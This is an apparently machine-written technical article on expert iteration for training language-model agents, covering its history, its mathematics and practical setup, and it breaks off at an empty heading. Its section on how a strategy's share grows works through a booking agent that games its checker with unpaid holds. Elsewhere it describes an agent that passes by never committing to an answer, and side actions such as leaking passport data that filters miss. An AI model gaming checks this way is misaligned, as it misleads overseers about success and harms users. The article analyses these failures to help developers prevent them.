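# Expert iteration for training language-model agents, and how longer-horizon feedback changes what they learn

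## What expert iteration is and where it came from

Expert iteration is a method for training a model on its own best attempts. The model tries a set of tasks many times, and the developer uses a scoring rule to select the attempts that went well. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on this small, chosen set of examples. The improved model then tries again. The method began in board games in 2017. Since 2022, researchers have used versions of it to train language models in mathematics, coding and translation. They have also used it to train agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser.

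### The vocabulary, through one example

Suppose an agent books travel through a website, and a user asks it for a return flight from London to Lisbon, leaving on 3 May and returning on 10 May, with one checked bag, for under £200. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the text of the open page, and responds with an *action*, like clicking a button, typing a date into a field, or declaring the task finished. It usually writes out some reasoning before acting.

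The *policy* is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what it has observed so far. On a page of search results, the policy might assign 60% probability to opening the cheapest fare, 25% to sorting by departure time, and divide the rest among all other actions. Because the choice is partly random, two attempts at the same request can go quite differently, and expert iteration depends on that variation.

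A *rollout* (or trajectory) is the full record of one attempt: observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. The *reward* is the score given to a rollout. In the simplest case, a program checks the booking system afterwards and gives 1 if the ticket matches the request and 0 if it doesn't. A *filter* is the rule that decides which rollouts to keep for training, and the *pass rate* is the share it keeps.

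The loop then runs as follows, and one pass through the first four steps is a *round*:

1. Sample. Run the current model on a few hundred travel requests, perhaps 32 times on each.
2. Score. Give every rollout a reward.
3. Filter. Keep the rollouts that scored well and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune. Train the model to reproduce the actions in the rollouts that remain.
5. Repeat, sampling from the new model.

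Step 4 is ordinary supervised learning. Reinforcement learning researchers call it *behaviour cloning*, which means training a model to reproduce recorded actions. A driving program might be trained this way on recordings of human drivers, but here the recordings come from the model itself. With a pass/fail filter, the reward only determines which rollouts are used for training. Fine-tuning never uses it to score individual actions. The model therefore learns nothing directly from failed rollouts and is trained to reproduce every action in successful ones, including any pointless clicks on the way to a correct booking.

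A model can improve by imitating its own rollouts if they are filtered first. Suppose it books the Lisbon flight correctly in one attempt out of ten. Training it only on the attempts that pass the filter moves it towards booking the flight correctly every time, to the extent that the filter can tell which bookings are correct.

### The apprentice and the expert

The name "expert iteration" comes from Anthony, Tian and Barber's 2017 paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The paper splits the learning of a game into planning, done by tree search, and generalisation, done by a neural network. Tree search is slow because it works through many possible continuations from the current position before it settles on a move. The network takes in a position and produces a move immediately, even for positions that no search has examined.

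In expert iteration, a network (the apprentice) learns to imitate the moves chosen by a search (the expert). The search then uses the improved network to decide which continuations to explore, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate. The search chooses better moves than the network because it spends more computation on each one, and training teaches the network to choose similar moves without searching. Anthony and colleagues tried this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

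DeepMind used the same idea that year in AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented the program as part of a long-standing ambition to do without human knowledge, which can be too expensive, too unreliable, or unavailable. AlphaGo Zero played against itself and ran a tree search at every position, guided by its network. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search had produced, and its forecast of the winner closer to the actual result. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the professional Lee Sedol.

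### When the expert became the model itself

Tree search suits games because a program can try a move, work out the reply and take the move back. On a travel website, a program can't easily simulate the response to a click, and a paid booking is hard to undo. Searching over language is also hard because the number of possible next sentences is enormous.

Much of the work on language models therefore replaced the search with a cruder method, sampling the same model many times and using a score to choose which samples to keep. The "expert" is then the model plus this filter. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) makes the substitution explicit, drawing random samples from the model where the 2017 method used tree search.

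Replacing tree search with sampling and filtering has drawbacks. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, a company's account of its own agent system, that tree search provably improves on its apprentice, while a verifier (a program or model that checks the work) can accept a wrong result or reject a right one. "Provably" is a little strong, since a search that stops early can also settle on a bad move, but the contrast is real. If the booking agent's checker looks only for a confirmation page, it will accept bookings for the wrong month, and the next model will learn to make them. Sampling also leaves the filter with nothing to select if the model never completes a certain kind of booking, a limit that search can sometimes overcome.

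### From STaR to ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) already faced that ceiling when they applied the loop to reasoning in language models in *STaR*, which cites the 2017 work as an inspiration. They had thousands of questions with answers but very few worked solutions. They showed GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few examples with written reasoning, had it reason through every question, and kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Each round of fine-tuning on this reasoning started again from the original model to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

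However, questions that the model kept getting wrong contributed nothing, and progress eventually stopped. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with "rationalization", in which they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. This sped up learning in their arithmetic experiments, but it may do more harm than good elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, they saw a substantial rise in solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, which a filter that checks only answers can't catch.

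STaR needs an answer key, and many tasks have none. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) instead used a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons between responses. For each prompt, RAFT sampled several responses, kept the one that the reward model ranked highest, and fine-tuned the current model on the responses it kept. Because the method ranks responses only against others to the same prompt, the absolute scale of the reward hardly matters, and every prompt supplies a training example, even when all its responses are poor. If a booking agent failed every attempt at a request, this method would train it on the highest-ranked failure, whereas a pass/fail filter would drop the request.

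RAFT was appealing partly because it needs less memory than PPO, the most common policy-gradient method for this job. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the probability of sampled actions in proportion to reward. PPO typically needs four models in memory at once, while RAFT samples, scores and trains in separate stages, so the developer can load one model at a time.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning, since sampling still takes a lot of compute. A "Grow" step samples a large set of outputs. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune on that set, raising the reward threshold from 0.7 up to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1, so that each step uses fewer, higher-scoring examples. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 for the starting model to 77.8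 after one batch and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second batch. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much training data as the single batch provided. The same reward model filtered the data and produced these figures, so they partly measure how well the policy had adapted to that model. Human raters judged ReST's translations better than the supervised baseline's, which partly addresses this concern.

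Gulcehre and colleagues also mention that a threshold can favour gambles when chance affects the outcome, a problem they could set aside in their translation task. Suppose the travel agent's reward is money saved and the filter keeps only the largest savings. An agent that waits for a price drop will sometimes save a lot but more often miss the flight. The filter keeps the lucky rollouts for training and discards those in which the agent missed the flight.

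ReST-EM, the version in Singh and colleagues, is the simplest of the four. The reward is binary (the mathematical answer is correct, the code passes its tests), the training data includes no human-written solutions, and every round starts training again from the base model. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, the statistical procedure from which they derive the loop. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each coding problem, then kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Their PaLM 2 models learned more from these filtered solutions than from human-written ones, even when the comparison used one solution per question from each set, on about 5,000 questions.

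Their experiments also give some idea of how much repeating the process helps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times the usual number of samples. The gap is small, and elsewhere in the paper they say that running such experiments several times to measure the noise would have cost too much. On the coding problems, the second round made test results worse while training results kept rising. They suspect overfitting, since there were only 2,342 training problems. Restarting from the base model also seems to help with transfer to other tasks. Compared with continuing from the previous round's model, it did about equally well on the coding task and substantially better on HumanEval, a different coding test.

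### One loop under several names

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, filtered behaviour cloning and self-training are often other names for this loop. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR, ReST-EM and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one approach, whose core is building training data by sampling and verification.

The names differ in emphasis. "Rejection sampling" refers to discarding bad samples, and Singh and colleagues treat rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a single round of their method. "Filtered behaviour cloning" comes from reinforcement learning and exactly describes the default form of ReST. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more elaborate training objectives, but found that plain behaviour cloning on the filtered data did best. "Self-training" is an older and looser term that includes methods with no outside check. One experiment from 2022, which Singh and colleagues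 count as a single round of the loop, kept whichever answer the model gave most often, so a consistently wrong answer would pass the filter. A reader can't reliably tell from a method's name how many rounds it ran or where the scores came from, and has to look these up.

The term "expert iteration" has begun to be used more broadly. The AutoFyn system of Hasan and colleagues leaves the model's weights frozen and stores the lessons of each round in files for use in the next. They call the correspondence with the 2017 method structural, which is fair, but expert iteration usually means a loop that changes the weights.

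Later work has mostly tried to reduce the waste and the side effects. V-STaR, one of many descendants that *RL-STaR* (2024) lists, trains a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions, so failed attempts are also used. *Re-ReST* (2024) applies self-training to language agents and adds a "reflector" to get good samples more efficiently, though it assumes that ground-truth feedback is available during training. *ReST-RL* (2025) selects the openings of earlier attempts, samples new continuations from them and uses these for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. STaR itself remains a standard point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and warns that it often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

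### Why the horizon matters

STaR, RAFT, ReST and ReST-EM all score an output as soon as it is finished. The timing does no harm for a mathematics problem, because a correct answer stays correct, but a travel booking that looks right when it is made may turn out to be wrong later.

An agent booking a flight might pick the cheapest fare and reach the confirmation page in six clicks. The rollout would look excellent if scored then, but two weeks later the traveller learns at the airport that the fare excluded their bag, or that nobody could have made the forty-minute connection. In another rollout, the agent reads the baggage rules and asks the user how their name appears in the passport. It looks slow because it has booked nothing after ten steps, but the traveller gets to Lisbon with their suitcase.

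The filter can select rollouts only by consequences that have appeared by the time of scoring. "Horizon" has more than one meaning in this field, but it basically refers to how far ahead training takes consequences into account. If one filter scores rollouts at the confirmation page and another scores the same batch after the trip, each can keep the rollouts the other discards, and the models trained on them will learn to book differently.

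## How one round changes the model

Fine-tuning on the kept rollouts makes the actions in them more likely. The size of the increase depends on how often the old model took each action and how often the rollouts containing it passed the filter. In an idealised case, a short formula gives the exact increase. Real training departs from it, mostly in ways a developer can anticipate.

### The training objective

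Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, and $h_t$ for everything the agent has observed and done before that step. The old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ produces the rollouts, each rollout receives a reward $R(\tau)$, and the filter keeps those whose reward reaches a threshold $c$. Fine-tuning then searches for model weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\mathbf{1}[R(\tau)\ge c]\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

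The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a kept rollout and 0 for any other. A rollout's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the website's responses, so its log-probability is a sum. The sum here includes only the agent's terms, because the website's terms don't depend on the model's weights and training can ignore them. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training autonomous agents, uses the same sum over actions for its filtered fine-tuning baselines.

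Small differences in how developers write this sum can matter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives correct outputs a weight of 1 and incorrect ones 0, as above, but also divides each output's sum by its length in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). This division favours an agent's shorter successes. If one way of booking uses a fifth as many tokens as another, its opening action counts five times as much in training.

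### The old policy, conditioned on success

Suppose fine-tuning fitted the kept rollouts perfectly. The new policy would then be the old one conditioned on success: in each situation, it would choose each action as often as the old policy did in rollouts that went on to pass. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives the result from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a\mid h)=\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid h)\times\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

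Here $Q(h,a)$ is the old policy's pass rate after it takes action $a$ in situation $h$, and $V(h)$ is its pass rate from that situation averaged over all its actions. An action with twice the average pass rate becomes twice as likely.

On the search results page, the booking agent opens the cheapest fare 60% of the time, sorts by departure time 25% of the time, and does something else 15% of the time. Suppose 80% of rollouts pass after sorting and 40% pass after anything else, so 50% pass overall. One perfect round raises sorting from 25% to 40% and lowers opening the cheapest fare from 60% to 48%. If the agent behaves as before after leaving this page, its pass rate from this page rises from 50% to 56%. Always sorting would raise it to 80%, so the round achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

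The gain can be far smaller. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and that the old policy chooses equally often. One round raises overall success from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the possible improvement. When no action affects the outcome much, successful rollouts look almost the same as the rest, so training on them changes the policy little.

Russo proves that this perfect update can't lower the pass rate. He also shows that the relative improvement in each situation, counting only the change made there, equals a measure of how far the policy has moved. A developer could therefore estimate the gain by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities along existing successful rollouts, without sampling new ones. It is still an open question how well this works in realistic training. "Improvement" here means only a higher pass rate under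 the chosen filter, which an exploit can also produce.

With a graded reward, the choice of threshold changes what counts as success. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions, 99 of them erratic with an average reward of 0.5 and one reliable with an average of 0.9. A moderately high threshold raised the average reward more than an unbiased pass/fail conversion, because the reliable action cleared it nearly every time. Beyond a certain point, raising the threshold lowered the average reward, because only the erratic actions' lucky results cleared it often enough.

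### Why real rounds fall short of this

The formula assumes unlimited rollouts. If the model attempts the Lisbon booking 32 times and passes 10% of the time, the filter keeps about three rollouts, and the model trains on whatever those three happen to contain.

The model also fits the successful rollouts imperfectly. Russo shows that if its loss on them exceeds the best possible loss by $\Delta$, its pass rate differs from the ideal by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ is 1 if the environment always responds to an action in the same way. With $M=1$, an excess loss of 0.02 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. The bound guarantees little for long agent tasks because $\Delta$ adds up over the whole rollout. In a rollout of 2,000 tokens, an excess of 0.02 is an average of just 0.00001 per token.

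Developers often deliberately stop fine-tuning before the model fully fits its training data. In Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM algorithm, fine-tuning continues only while the reward on a separate set of validation problems improves. Stopping early also keeps the model close to its starting point, which matters because the objective doesn't penalise moving away from it.

On a live website, some successes also depend on luck. The kept rollouts may come mostly from days when the airline offered a cheap fare. Fine-tuning can teach the new model to repeat the clicks from those days, but it has no effect on fares, so the model may do worse than the kept rollouts suggest.

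The last difference is generalisation across tasks. The formula treats each situation separately, while a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Training it to read the baggage rules on the Lisbon booking will probably make it read them for Madrid too, even if it has never completed a Madrid booking. This generalisation is much of the reason for training on a few hundred tasks. Bad habits learned on one task can also spread to others, and the formula can't predict how far good or bad habits will spread.

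### Filtering and fine-tuning as expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation, the procedure behind ReST-EM, fits models that involve something unobserved. In the derivation by Singh and colleagues, the unobserved part is which rollout leads to success. Let $O$ be the event that an attempt at task $x$ succeeds. The aim is to maximise

$$\log p_\theta(O\mid x)=\log\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau\mid x)\,p(O\mid x,\tau)$$

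Nobody can add up every possible rollout, so the derivation introduces a second distribution over rollouts, $q$, and uses it to build a lower bound:

$$\log p_\theta(O\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[\log p(O\mid x,\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The last term, the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Expectation-maximisation raises the bound in two alternating steps.

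The E-step holds the model fixed and finds the best $q$, which weights each of the old policy's rollouts by its probability of counting as a success. With a pass/fail reward, this weighting removes the failures, so filtering the rollouts is the E-step.

The M-step holds $q$ fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Only the KL term depends on the weights, and minimising it is equivalent to fine-tuning on the kept rollouts, because both maximise the average of $\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ over the rollouts in $q$.

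If both steps were exact, the model's probability of success on the training tasks could never fall from one round to the next. In practice, developers approximate $q$ with samples and stop fine-tuning early, so this guarantee is only approximate, and it doesn't extend to new tasks. The derivation allows any filter in which a rollout's probability of counting as a success is a non-negative function of its reward that never decreases as the reward rises. For example, a developer can use a reward threshold or weight each rollout by its reward.

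### The first step as a policy gradient

The same update can also be derived from reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let $\rho(\theta)$ be the model's pass rate. The gradient of $\rho$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the pass rate fastest. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla\rho(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

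This is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, without a baseline. A baseline is a number, often the average reward, that the developer subtracts from every reward so that below-average rollouts make their actions less likely.

Before the weights have moved, the model being trained is still the model that produced the rollouts, so the gradient of the fine-tuning objective $J$ equals the policy gradient. Averaging over only the kept rollouts divides the gradient by the pass rate, which makes it longer but, as Russo shows, doesn't change its direction. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result starting from GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several rollouts of the same task. It removes some of GRPO's terms and ends up with the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Failed rollouts contribute nothing to this gradient,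 but they tend to become less likely anyway because probabilities must add up to one.

After the first step, a policy gradient would need fresh rollouts from the updated model, while fine-tuning continues with the old ones. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe fine-tuning on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof. Let $u$ be a rollout's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The new pass rate is the average of $u\,R(\tau)$ over the old rollouts. Since $u\ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$, replacing $u$ with $1+\log u$ gives a lower bound on the new pass rate, and this bound equals $J(\theta)$ plus a constant.

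The two sides of the bound are equal only at $u=1$, before training has changed anything. If a rollout has become ten times as likely, it counts as 3.3 in the bound instead of 10. Fine-tuning on old data therefore gains less and less from making the same rollout more likely, and it is heavily penalized if any kept rollout becomes very unlikely. This makes training more stable than it is with methods that also make failures less likely, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out, but running many epochs (full passes through the data) takes the model well away from the policy-gradient path.

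If each round restarts from the base model, as in ReST-EM, the equality no longer holds after the first round. The rollouts then come from the latest model, but the first gradient step starts from the base model's weights.

Capping the number of rollouts kept per task changes how much weight each task gets in training. Suppose the agent passes an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, with 32 rollouts of each. The filter keeps about 29 easy rollouts and three hard ones. A cap of ten per task reduces this to ten and three, and a cap of one usually gives both tasks equal weight. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that counting every success equally maximises the average pass rate, while averaging the successes within each task maximises something close to the average logarithm of the pass rate. With the logarithm,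 a small gain on the hard task counts nine times as much as the same gain on the easy one.

Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the logarithm the principled choice because ordinary supervised learning also maximises the log-probability of correct answers. Davis and Recht doubt that this argument carries over to tasks with many correct answers, and they see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate. They add that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under either objective, since both are highest when every attempt passes. A real model has limited capacity and only a few rounds of training, so the weighting can still affect which tasks the model improves on.

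Deduplication, the removal of repeated rollouts, again changes how much weight each method gets in the training data. If the agent completes one kind of booking with the same six clicks every time, twenty successes may shrink to a single training example, while a method that varies slightly each time keeps all twenty.

### How a strategy's share grows

The formula for single actions also applies to whole strategies. Suppose the checker accepts any reservation that matches the request, including an unpaid hold. In strategy A, the agent buys the ticket as intended and passes 60% of the time. In strategy B, the agent exploits the checker by placing a hold and declaring the task finished, and it always passes.

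Suppose the agent begins by using B in 10% of its rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the filter keeps all 100 that use B and 540 of the 900 that use A. B therefore makes up 100 of the 640 kept rollouts, or 15.6%. If fine-tuning reproduces that mix and the pass rates stay fixed, the odds of B against A multiply every round by B's pass rate over A's:

$$\frac{\text{share of B}}{\text{share of A}}\;\text{after } n \text{ rounds}=\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\left(\frac{1.0}{0.6}\right)^{n}$$

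| Rounds completed | Share of rollouts using B | Overall pass rate | Rollouts that buy the right ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 46.2% | 78.5% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 83.5% | 24.7% |

The pass rate rises steadily from 64% to 83.5% while the share of travellers who get a ticket falls by more than half, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would miss the decline.

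The growth depends on the gap between the pass rates, so exploits spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do properly. If the agent improves until 90% of its honest bookings pass, the odds of B grow by only 11% a round. If only 10% of them pass, B rises from 10% to 52.6% in a single round.

This is a problem for per-task caps, which give hard tasks more weight. Suppose honest work passes 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, and B starts at 10% on both. B then makes up about 18% of the data if the developer trains on everything the filter keeps, and about 32% if the developer takes an equal number of passing rollouts from each task.

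Reusing old data slows the growth. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, restarts from the same base model in each round of supervised fine-tuning and trains on the verified rollouts from all rounds so far. In the example above, combining the data from the first two rounds would put B at 19.7% after the second round instead of 23.6%. Restarting alone wouldn't remove the exploit, because the base model would learn it again from the kept rollouts.

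### What sampling misses

The strategy-share rule applies only to strategies that turn up among the rollouts. If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

*ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses the same expression for the chance of at least one success. If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 rollouts is about 9.5%. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 30,000 rollouts. The behaviour must also pass the filter to become a training example. If it passes half the time, the chance that 1,000 rollouts produce at least one training example drops to about 4.9%.

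Training cannot directly reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the rollouts, whether it is a useful skill or an exploit. Davis and Recht note that more sophisticated policy gradient methods do not remove this limit. Generalisation from other behaviours might still make the missing one more likely. Russo suggests deliberately adding exploration when collecting rollouts, since the loop itself never forces the model to try anything new.

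Rare behaviours also make results vary between runs. If ten teams each ran one round of 1,000 rollouts, about one of them would see the 1-in-10,000 exploit. That team might keep 500 rollouts, including the one with the exploit. The exploit would then make up 0.2% of the training data, twenty times its original probability, and would be more likely at the start of the next round. The other nine teams would not see the exploit and might conclude that their setup was safe.

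### Why useless and harmful actions are reinforced too

Because the filter judges only whole rollouts, fine-tuning reinforces mistakes along with the actions that led to success.

Suppose the agent books a flight for June instead of May, notices the mistake, cancels the booking, and books the right flight. The rollout passes, and fine-tuning on it makes the cancellation more likely in that situation, which is useful, but also makes the original June booking more likely.

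A large number of rollouts can partly correct this. If agents that book the wrong month often fail to notice, the pass rate after that action is below average, and the formula lowers its probability overall. An action that doesn't affect the outcome has an average pass rate, so its probability should stay the same. With few kept rollouts, chance can easily outweigh these tendencies. Suppose the agent signs the traveller up to a newsletter in 20% of its rollouts, and this doesn't affect whether they pass. There is about a one in five chance that three or more of eight kept rollouts will include the signup, and the next model will then learn to sign people up more often.

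Some actions also spread because they accompany a successful strategy. If the agent always opens the help page before placing a hold and never opens it otherwise, the rate of opening the help page will rise from 10% to 58.8% along with the exploit, even if opening the page contributes nothing to its success.

More data doesn't help with harm that the filter can't detect. An agent that gives the traveller's passport number to an advertiser may pass the filter just as often as one that doesn't, so even perfect fitting would leave the behaviour as common as before.

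## Setting up the loop for an agent that uses tools

Much of what the model learns in a round depends on choices the developer makes before training starts, such as which tasks to use, which rollouts to keep and which parts of them to train on. Published loops differ on almost all of these. Few papers vary one setting at a time, so the argument for a particular setting often relies on simple arithmetic.

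### Tasks and first successes

A task provides training data only if the model sometimes passes it, but teaches little if the model always passes. A developer can find the tasks in between by running the starting model about ten times on each candidate. Tasks that the model never passes are worth trying again in later rounds.

Task difficulty can vary a lot within one collection. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs. On one set of tasks, 62.3% of their rollouts passed the tests, but only 12% did on a second set from the same collection.

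The developer should keep some tasks out of training to measure progress. A hundred is a small number for this, because if the agent passes 20% of them, the standard error is four percentage points, which is often more than the pass rate improves in one round.

If the model almost never succeeds, the loop needs demonstrations to start from, usually successful rollouts from a stronger model. With a 1% pass rate, 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks would produce only about 160 successes in 16,000 rollouts, probably on the easiest tasks. A few hundred demonstrations can be enough to get past this stage. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful rollouts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

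The drawback is that the model also picks up the stronger model's habits from the demonstrations. If an odd behaviour appears after several rounds, the developer should check whether the demonstrations contain it before attributing it to the loop.

### Sampling and filtering

More rollouts per task make a hard task more likely to contribute training data. If the agent passes a task 10% of the time, four attempts give a 34% chance of at least one success, and 32 attempts give 97%. Singh and colleagues could sample 32 or 64 attempts per task because each was a single written solution. Agent rollouts take much more compute, and *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains agents that can speak while they work, uses four per task.

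*AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. The model makes one attempt per problem but can repair its output up to eight times, or 16 in the last round. More attempts succeed this way, but the training data then contains more repairs than correct first attempts.

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. Near zero, the model almost always takes its most likely action, so 32 attempts may be nearly identical. At high temperatures it starts to make malformed tool calls, which are more likely to occur in longer rollouts. If randomness spoils 1% of steps, about 40% of 50-step rollouts will contain at least one spoiled step. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled each token from the 40 most likely. For an agent, it makes sense to try a few temperatures and pick the one at which the model solves the most tasks at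 least once, even if its average pass rate is slightly lower.

The simplest filter keeps every successful rollout. Its results are easy to interpret, but it treats a rollout that completes a booking cleanly and one that completes it chaotically as equally good.

A threshold on a graded reward can separate correct answers from unsure ones if the developer sets it carefully. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for training agents on scientific tasks, gives some of its agents a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for saying they are unsure. A threshold of 0.5 would keep only correct answers. A threshold of 0 would also keep the unsure ones, so an agent could pass every time by never committing to an answer, and training would make this strategy more common.

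Keeping a top fraction of rollouts, say the best quarter, guarantees some training data in every round. If the developer ranks the whole batch together, most of the kept rollouts will come from easy tasks. Ranking within each task, as RAFT does, avoids this but keeps some failed rollouts.

A model judge can score qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is fair. It is also the filter most likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. Where a program can check part of the work, the work should have to pass both the program's check and the judge's.

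Programs can check how an agent reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. *Never Stop Thinking* limits how much the agent says before its final answer and requires at least two tool calls on questions that need several facts. *ActICL* (2026), which trains agents to gather their own context with tools, keeps only rollouts with valid tool calls, permitted resource use and fully correct answers. Such rules remove some rollouts that succeed despite sloppy work, but the agent can satisfy them in unhelpful ways, such as making a pointless second search.

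*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the filter to individual steps. A hand check of 20 rollouts found that even in failed ones, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. A critic model therefore marks which steps to train on, so that the model can also learn from the good steps in failed rollouts. In the earlier example, where an agent books June, notices the mistake and corrects it, a good critic would exclude the mistake and keep the correction. However, much of what the model learns now depends on the critic's labels, which makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the outcome reward.

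Easy tasks still produce most of the successes. The usual remedy is to cap the number of rollouts kept per task, and Lauffer and colleagues found that too many rollouts of the same task hurt performance. Narayanan and colleagues instead chose tasks with probability proportional to one minus their recent pass rate. Under this rule, tasks with pass rates of 10% and 90% yield the same number of successes, and a task with a 50% pass rate yields nearly three times as many as either. The rule wastes less computation than discarding surplus successes, but it gives the most attempts to tasks that the agent never passes.

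### Which tokens to train on

The record of a rollout includes text the agent didn't write, such as search results and error messages. Standard practice is to mask this text, leaving it in the model's context but excluding it from the training loss. Without a mask, fine-tuning would train the booking agent to reproduce last week's fares. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, gives the same reason for masking: the model should learn when and how to inspect a database, and doesn't need to memorise its rows.

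Mistakes in the mask are easy to make and hard to notice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends building the mask segment by segment while recording the rollout. The code should then check that the mask is as long as the text, contains only zeros and ones, and leaves at least one token to train on. A mask that is off by a few tokens would pass these checks, so printing and reading the unmasked text of several rollouts is also worthwhile.

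Masking tool output may limit what the model learns. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 model on 50,000 rollouts in a computer terminal, with and without a mask on the terminal's output, then trained both versions with GRPO in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, both versions of the smaller model scored about 4.5% after fine-tuning. After GRPO, the unmasked version reached 7.2% and the masked one 5.6%. The larger unmasked model did slightly worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Zhang and colleagues also found that training on actions alone made the model worse than the base model at predicting what a command would do.

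The benefit appeared only after GRPO, and the fine-tuning data came from a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the mask would help expert iteration. Predicting tool outputs can also distort behaviour. *ECHO* (2026) added such predictions to reinforcement learning and found that a weight of 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into actions whose outputs were easy to predict but no longer useful. Masking remains the safer default for expert iteration.

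### Restarting, continuing and stopping

After each round, the developer can fine-tune the original model again or continue from the latest checkpoint. Continuing takes less compute because each round needs only a short period of training on new rollouts, and *Never Stop Thinking* does it this way. However, a bad round then affects every later model. Restarting keeps the model closer to the original. It also makes the result easier to explain, since the final model is the original fine-tuned on one known set of data.

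In each round, Aviary (Narayanan et al.) continues training the latest model and keeps every successful rollout from earlier rounds in the training data. In the algorithm as written, every round also includes the seed demonstrations, so the model trains on the oldest data the most times.

The developer should stop the loop when the pass rate on held-out tasks stops rising. They should save every checkpoint, choose the best one using one set of held-out tasks, and report its result on another set, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well that checkpoint performs.

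The share of rollouts that the filter keeps is a poor measure of whether the model improved if the tasks or rules change between rounds. *AuXSpec* accepted 43% of attempts in its first round, 33% in its second and 45% in its third, but the second round used problems from a different website and the third allowed twice as many repairs.

### Aviary from start to finish

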